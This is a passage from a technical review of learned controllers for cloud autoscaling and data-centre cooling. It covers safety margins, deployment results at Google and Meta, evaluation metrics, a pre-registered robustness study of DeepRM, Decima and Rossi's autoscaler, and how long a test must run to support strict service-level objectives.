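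- margins calculated from three quarters of the record cover demand well enough in the remaining quarter, for each quarter in turn.

The last check allows coverage to fall 5 percentage points below the target. In a 48-hour quarter, it therefore accepts up to four hours with a shortage, although the target permits an average of only 2.4. Among the splits that pass, the controller picks the one with the lowest cost on past data. If none passes, it uses past data to choose and size a fallback, which is either a fixed capacity or the previous hour's demand plus a buffer.

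With 192 hours of simulated records, at least one split passed in 86 of 100 runs. Compared with always using the fallback, the controller reduced hours with a shortage from 5.80% to 4.77%. The combined cost of shortages and idle capacity rose by 0.0091, about 4%. This increase is unsurprising because the measure counts a shortage as five times as bad as idle capacity. By the newsvendor rule, the cost at that ratio is lowest when capacity covers demand in only 83% of hours for each resource.

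The fallback was sometimes less safe than using the margins. With 48 hours of records, no split passed, so the controller used the fallback in every run. A version that skipped the last two checks and used the margins anyway had 4.55 percentage points fewer shortages, though at a higher cost. However, the checks did prevent service-level promises based on too little evidence.

Results on real demand were inconclusive. Over five test periods from the Bitbrains trace, which records 500 virtual machines, shortages fell by 2.5 points on average, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 6.04 points to an increase of 0.42. A larger analysis of 48 overlapping cases found a clearer reduction of 1.89 points, but those cases share the same few time periods, so Xu and colleagues do not let them override the main result. Slow hardware also weakened the benefit. In simulation with 384 hours of records,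 a three-hour delay, a six-hour wait between changes and coarser capacity steps together cut the reduction from 0.64 points to 0.11, and the remaining reduction could be due to chance.

### Why passing the checks guarantees nothing

The 2.1% calculation applies to a split that the operator chose before looking at the data. Xu and colleagues' controller uses a single record to calculate the margins, check them and pick the cheapest split. With 384 hours of records, it compares 171 splits. The split it picks may be cheap partly because this record made its margins too thin, and no part of the record remains to test it. Choosing the split on one record and setting its margins on another would remove this problem.

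Separate records would not protect against change. The calculation is valid only if the order of the errors carries no information, so the next hour must resemble the recorded ones. Xu and colleagues simulated a rise of 15% in CPU demand and 25% in memory demand after the controller had set its margins, with the same slow hardware. The controller then ran short of capacity in 63% of hours. The fallback ran short in 72% because it was a fixed capacity that the controller had chosen from the same outdated record. A rule that followed the previous hour's demand ran short in 6.6%. A fallback is therefore little help against a change in demand unless it responds to recent measurements.

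Even without a change, 29 of the 86 runs that passed the checks missed the 95% target over the following ten days. The margins may still have been right, because if the true shortage rate were exactly 5%, about four in ten such periods would exceed it by chance. But an operator cannot assume that a run that passes the checks will meet the target over the next ten days. Even with enough CPU and memory, latency can also rise because of queues that the simulation leaves out.

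### Data-centre cooling

In data-centre cooling, the main limit is temperature, and a controller that saves too much energy can overheat equipment, damaging it or shutting it down. Meta (2022) warns that a single miscalculation in a live data centre could cause a loss of power. Zhan and colleagues say that production sites tolerate no safety violations, so the operator cannot allow any while the controller explores.

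Google's first system only recommended settings, which staff applied by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a newer system that was controlling the cooling directly by August 2018. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards actions with uncertain predictions and those that would break the operators' limits, then sends the best remaining action to the site. The site's own control system checks that action against a separate set of limits. If the learned controller breaks a limit, control passes smoothly to a neutral state, and staff can return to the old rules at any time. Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allows, which reduces the savings.

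The controller that Luo and colleagues tested uses a similar algorithm. Its reward counts only energy, because the team found it very hard to get building operators to give specific penalty values for breaking a limit. The controller obeys 59 limits on its own settings by considering only settings that satisfy them. Another 24 limits apply to measurements such as water temperature, which it can only predict. It scores up to 100,000 candidate actions and rejects those predicted to break a limit, leaving a wider margin when its models disagree. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action, so engineers had to work out which limits were necessary.

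Zhan and colleagues put the temperature limit into the reward as a penalty that grows with temperature. Leaving out terms for the water valves and the temperature of the supplied air, the reward is

reward = constant − β₁ × Σ (fan speed)³ − β₂ × Σ ln(1 + exp(temperature − limit))

where β₁ and β₂ are weights and the last sum covers the temperature sensors. Slowing a fan by 10% cuts its power use by 27%, so the incentive to save is strong. The temperature term is 0.007 at five degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 5.0 at five degrees above. The penalty therefore starts before a violation and keeps growing after it.

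This formula does not rule out overheating, so the operator first let the controller run 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room, then 6, and finally all of them. On a separate test rig with 22 servers, two other learned controllers saved energy but exceeded the temperature limit.

| Deployment | Main source of training data | Reported saving | Reported violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and Gao, Google data centres | Operating records | 12% at launch, about 30% after nine months | No count given |
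| Luo and colleagues, two commercial sites | Operating records, updated daily | 9% and 13% of plant energy | About as often as the rules |
| Zhan and colleagues, commercial data centre | Operating records only | 14–21% of cooling energy | None in 2,000 hours |
| Meta, one pilot region | Records and a physics simulator | 20% of supply-fan energy, 4% of water | Temperature never out of range |

The savings are not directly comparable. Luo and colleagues made the fairest comparison. They alternated daily between the learned controller and the rules for three months, discarded the two hours after each switch, and compared hours with similar weather and load. Google compared its system with past performance. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* notes that critics faulted an earlier Google claim of 40% savings for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Zhan and colleagues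 calculated their largest savings by comparing late autumn with two baseline days in May, and their measure covers the air-cooling units but not the chillers that supply them with cold water.

The violation figures also depend on how tight the limits are. Meta allows a wide range, 18 to 30°C and 13% to 80% relative humidity. Some of Luo and colleagues' limits were so tight that control under the old rules also violated them.

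Meta's *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) says the method is no longer an experiment, but the savings it cites still come from the pilot. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, finds that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the algorithms.

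## Testing whether a learned controller meets its objective

Before a learned controller takes over a service, the operator needs to know how often it will miss the objective and whether a well-tuned simple rule would cost less. No single score can measure both, and a short test provides little evidence of how often rare violations will occur.

### Measuring shortage, cost and churn separately

*Ready for Rain?* (2016), by the research group of the benchmarking consortium SPEC, compares the capacity a service needed at each moment with the capacity it had. It measures the average size of the shortage and the share of time spent short, and does the same for surplus capacity. A fifth measure, jitter, is the number of capacity changes per minute minus the number of demand changes per minute.

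One measure can hide what another reveals. Suppose demand is constant for a day and three controllers each fall short by a total of 60 replica-minutes:

| Mistake | Average shortage (replicas) | Share of time short | Longest shortage | Capacity changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One replica short for an hour | 0.042 | 4.2% | 60 min | 2 |
| Ten replicas short for six minutes | 0.042 | 0.42% | 6 min | 20 |
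| One replica short for 60 separate minutes | 0.042 | 4.2% | 1 min | 120 |

The controller that was ten replicas short has the lowest violation rate, but its queue could take far longer than six minutes to clear. Jitter can also be misleading, because a controller that does not respond to ten changes in demand in the morning and makes ten unnecessary changes in the afternoon has a jitter of zero.

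A test also needs to measure p99 latency and the share of late requests, counting rejected requests as failures, because users experience latency rather than missing replicas. The operating cost should include the resources the controller itself uses. *ScaleBench* (Wang, Alam and Ullah, 2026) ran two research autoscalers inside a Kubernetes cluster and found that one used about three times as much CPU as the other but less than a third of the memory.

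A controller's violation rate alone does not show how much serious harm it does. Google's main internal autoscaler, Autopilot, sets memory limits for jobs, and a task that exceeds its limit may be killed. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) compares two of the autoscaler's methods on 5,000 jobs each. The machine-learning method had 0.013 kills per task per day, against 0.002 for a method based on simple statistics. But most Google jobs can absorb an occasional loss, and the machine-learning method had fewer cases of a job being seriously affected (98 against 131). The paper counts a case when a job's kills in a day reach five or a seventh of its tasks, whichever is higher.

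### The training reward as a test score

The designer chooses the weights that combine these measures into a reward, so a good score may reflect the weights more than the service. On the invented service with λ = 1, the reward is higher for 4 replicas than for 5, although only 5 meets the objective. *Ready for Rain?* similarly objects to cost-based scores in general because they depend on the assumed penalty for under-provisioning.

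In *Can Reinforcement Learning be Generalized for Efficient Auto-Scaling in Containerized Clouds?*, Santos, Reppas and colleagues evaluate their autoscaler by accumulated reward, average replicas, average latency and average CPU use. None of these measures how often latency exceeded the limit, which was 3 seconds for their shopping application. The reward's resource term is 1 minus CPU utilisation, so a controller that wasted capacity by leaving processors idle would score well on it.

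Rossi's autoscaler made about 1,500 reconfigurations per test window, compared with 56 for the threshold rule. Its cost function gives reconfigurations a weight of only 0.01, so if each one counts as 1 before weighting, the extra reconfigurations add about 14 cost units. At a weight of 0.30, they would add about 433.

When Khilji and colleagues recalculated the total cost of the finished runs with different weights, the same controller won in every condition and at every weight they tried, so the weights affected only the margin. (They report the threshold rule's original lead as 99 units in this analysis but 86 in their main results, and do not explain the difference.) An operator whose service drops connections at each reconfiguration would still want to know about the 1,500 changes, which barely show in the total cost.

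### Nine predictions about three learned systems

Operators rarely use learned controllers, and a common explanation is that the controllers cope badly with production conditions. Khilji and colleagues wanted to test this explanation on three influential systems. DeepRM allocates resources to jobs, Decima schedules jobs made up of dependent stages, and Rossi's autoscaler adjusts the number and size of containers.

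They subjected each system to three disturbances:

- delayed measurements, by 10 seconds for DeepRM and Rossi;
- a workload with more very large jobs or very long requests;
- small changes to the learned controller's inputs, chosen to mislead it.

Khilji and colleagues tested nine predictions, each that the learned system would do worse than the non-learning comparator supplied with its code. They fixed the predictions, disturbance sizes and statistical tests in writing beforehand. Each test used 30 pairs of runs. Both controllers in a pair faced the same workload, so differences in traffic largely cancelled out. The pairs came from 30 random seeds for DeepRM and Decima and from 30 non-overlapping windows of one recorded workload for Rossi. Khilji and colleagues also corrected for the higher chance of a false positive when running nine tests.

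The table gives the comparator's score minus the learned system's. Lower scores are better, so a positive difference favours learning.

| System and score | Undisturbed | Delay | Heavier workload | Misleading inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM, mean slowdown | +24.5 | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
| Rossi, cost | −85.8 | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |
| Decima, mean job completion time | 3.0% better | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |

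Seven of the nine predictions failed. The two that succeeded, both for Rossi, are weak confirmations because the threshold rule was already cheaper before any disturbance. The test also compared the systems' scores under the disturbance, not how much each system deteriorated, so a prediction could count as failed even if the learned system lost most of a large initial lead.

The seven failures also do not show that the learned systems are robust. DeepRM's lead under delay depended partly on how the test handled outdated decisions. If a delayed decision was no longer possible, the test took no action, and this happened to the comparator in 68.6% of steps. When Khilji and colleagues substituted the first job that would fit, DeepRM's lead shrank by 63% but did not disappear.

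Decima's results varied with the size of the disturbance. At the planned delay it beat its comparator on all 30 seeds, but at a quarter of that delay it lost on 24 of 30. Under the heavier workload it won on only 16 seeds, and its average lead came from a few large wins. Decima beat a stronger scheduler, which favours the job with the least remaining work, in all four conditions. The published 21% improvement came from a live cluster, and the released simulator cannot reproduce that comparison.

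The misleading inputs changed DeepRM's preferred action in about 70% of states but hardly affected its results, possibly because many of its actions are nearly equivalent. Khilji and colleagues tested this explanation by retraining DeepRM with 3 visible choices instead of 10, but the inputs did no detectable extra damage, and the cause remains unknown.

### A stronger comparator for Rossi's autoscaler

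Rossi's lead of 965 units under delay was the largest result for autoscaling, but most of it was due to the poor performance of the threshold rule used for comparison. The rule reacted to utilisation from ten seconds earlier, so it kept adding replicas after it had enough and removing them after it had too few. The replica count swung between its minimum and maximum, and load repeatedly reached about three times capacity.

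Khilji and colleagues replaced it with a controller that follows the Kubernetes HPA specification, with a 50% CPU target. The HPA's 10% tolerance and five-minute wait before removing replicas keep a few outdated readings from making the replica count oscillate.

| Condition | Rossi's advantage over the threshold rule | Rossi's advantage over the HPA equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | −85.8 | −31.6 |
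| Delayed measurements | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| Heavier workload | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Misleading inputs | −91.0 | −36.8 |

Rossi's advantage under delay fell from 965 units to 23 when the comparison was with the HPA equivalent, which was cheaper in the other three conditions. In those three conditions, the threshold rule was about 54 units cheaper than the HPA equivalent, so an operator who tested only with fresh measurements would prefer the threshold rule. It stayed competitive with delays of up to 2 seconds but fell far behind from 5 seconds on.

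The HPA's settings also affected the result. Khilji and colleagues tried CPU targets of 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, each with and without the five-minute wait. Under delay, Rossi beat only three of these eight combinations and lost to the other five. It won by 62 units at 40% with the wait, by 23 at 50% with the wait, and by 12 at 40% without it. These cautious settings keep more spare capacity, which Rossi's cost function also penalizes.

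Wang and colleagues found a similar effect on a real cluster. The HPA missed a 500 ms limit on 1.00% of requests with a 50% CPU target and on 4.71% with an 80% target. A decentralised research autoscaler missed it on 4.50%, which looks slightly better than the HPA at the 80% target but much worse than the HPA at 50%. Another research autoscaler, PBScaler, missed the limit on 29.50% of requests despite running many replicas. These figures come from one application and one 36-minute workload, but they fit the warning by Straesser, Eismann and colleagues (2023), in *Autoscaler Evaluation and Configuration*, that configuration strongly affects how an autoscaler performs.

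Whether the controller keeps learning during the test can matter even more. Under delay, Rossi's policy beat the threshold rule by 965 units when it kept learning but trailed it by 234 when frozen.

The study covers only three systems, two of which share authors, and its simulators leave out contention between programs, very short bursts and other causes of high tail latency. The HPA comparison also uses Rossi's weighted cost, so it does not show which controller had fewer violations. The study is good evidence that the published advantage depends on the comparator, but weak evidence about how either controller would perform on a live service.

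### How long a clean test has to be

Thirty paired windows can be enough to compare two controllers' average costs, because every window provides a cost for both. But thirty is far too few to check whether a controller meets a strict objective, because most windows contain no violations even under a mediocre controller.

Suppose a controller violates its objective in a share p of windows, and the windows are independent. The probability of n windows without a violation is

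(1 − p)ⁿ

If each window independently has probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing no violations in n windows is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. A test with no violations therefore rules out only violation rates above about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 30 windows without a violation, the true rate could still be about 10%. After 240 windows, the stated length of a run in RLScale-Bench, it could still be about 1.25%, which is 12.5 times the 0.1% that a 99.9% objective allows. Supporting that objective takes about 3,000 windows without a violation, or 12.5 hours at 15 seconds each.

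In the invented service, running 4 replicas exceeds the 0.1% violation budget sixfold but still has a 24% chance of getting through a 240-window test without a violation. If a designer tests ten equally bad controllers, there is about a 93% chance that at least one will pass. The designer should therefore test the selected controller again on new traffic.

A test that allows no violations can also reject good controllers. With 5 replicas, the service comfortably meets its objective but has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 windows without a violation. A fairer test would run for 30,000 windows, a little over five days, and accept up to 20 violations. Passing would still rule out violation rates above 0.1% at 95% confidence, and the service with 5 replicas would pass about 92% of the time.

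These calculations assume independent windows, but consecutive windows share the same traffic and often the same queue. If violations come in bursts of 20 windows, a 0.1% violation rate means one burst per 20,000 windows. Ruling out a higher rate then takes about 60,000 windows without a violation, or more than ten days, and even that period may not include a product launch or holiday. Replaying the same recorded day with new random seeds does not help, because it adds no new traffic.

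Khilji and colleagues checked whether their 30 Rossi windows were correlated, since all came from one continuous recording. The correlation between neighbouring windows was below 0.25. If correlation fades steadily with distance, the 30 windows carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. Their conclusions held when they resampled the windows in blocks of 5 and 10 to preserve the correlation.

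### What production systems use

Autopilot is the best-documented production autoscaler, and in 2020 it managed over 48% of the resources used across Google's machines. Its machine-learning method runs many simple models for each job. Each model scores every possible CPU or memory limit by how often past usage was above it, how often usage was below it, and whether choosing it would change the current limit. Autopilot then uses the limit chosen by the model whose past choices would have scored best.

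Rzadca and colleagues compare setting a job's limit to a bandit problem, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a learner finds out how good an option is only by trying it. But once Autopilot knows a job's usage, it can calculate how well nearly every other limit would have worked, so it does not have to try a dangerously low limit to learn that it is too low.

For replica counts, Autopilot uses a more cautious rule. By default, it divides the peak or 95th-percentile CPU use over the past three days by a target. About three-quarters of jobs then wait two or three days before removing replicas, whereas the standard HPA waits five minutes.

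Autopilot optimises a weighted cost, but Google evaluated it on separate measures. Among 500 jobs that switched to it from manual limits, unused memory fell from 75% of the limit to 20%. Counting each job's days separately, days with at least one memory kill fell from 348 in the month before the switch to 48 afterwards. Autopilot changed limits far more often than human operators did, but a job's limits stayed the same on about 70% of days.

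Google tests each new method in stages. It first tries the method on recorded usage, then runs it alongside the existing one without acting on its decisions, then lets it control a small group of jobs. Finally, Google rolls the method out one cluster at a time, with gaps of several hours, so that engineers can reverse the rollout.

Meta's current autoscaler also relies on simple models. Gao, Poghosyan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Prediction System for Proactive Autoscaling*, describe a system that forecasts each service's demand for the next half hour and sets capacity to

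forecast + α × σ

where σ is the typical size of past forecast errors and α is a safety factor that engineers set for each service. The forecast combines the daily pattern with a linear correction, and the system refits it before every prediction. In tests on nine services, this method had an average error of 6.7%, compared with 7.2% when a neural network supplied the inputs to the correction.

An early version of Meta's controller removed capacity too quickly when traffic was low, which risked a shortage when traffic rose again. Meta now limits reductions to about 5% per prediction cycle, so halving a service's capacity takes about seven hours. Before the controller took over Meta's web service, it ran for two weeks alongside the old system without controlling anything. Gao and colleagues estimate that it saves 118,000 servers a day. They also report fewer and smaller underestimates of demand,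 but don't give a rate of service-level violations.

Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its AlphaEvolve system discovered a simple rule for Borg, Google's cluster scheduler, that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes building a learned model directly into Borg. If the model had run on separate servers, Borg would have had to schedule them, and a failure in either Borg or the model could have brought down the other.

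None of these systems is a reinforcement-learning policy that sets replica counts on its own. Such a policy may exist, since companies do not publish everything they run. Learned policies do control cooling at some data centres.

### Where rules react too late

The best argument for learned control is that a reactive rule requests replicas only after a burst has begun, so the service has only its spare capacity to handle the extra load until they are ready. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of 60 studies of machine-learning autoscalers identified delays in measuring and acting as the main unresolved problems. A learned controller that recognised the signs of a burst could request replicas before the load arrived.

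But a forecast with a safety margin can do this too, as Meta's system does, and is easier to check than a learned policy. Reinforcement learning has more to offer when decisions depend on one another, such as choosing which linked jobs to run first and on which machines. This may be why Decima held up better than Rossi against a stronger comparator. Khilji and colleagues point out that the most credible results for reinforcement learning are in load balancing and simple scaling, where conventional rules already work well.

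A fair test of whether a learned controller anticipates bursts would measure violations from the start of each burst until the first new replica is ready. It would compare the controller with a forecast-based rule and with an HPA whose target is low enough that all three cost the same. If the costs differed, a controller could appear to anticipate bursts when it was only running more replicas all day.
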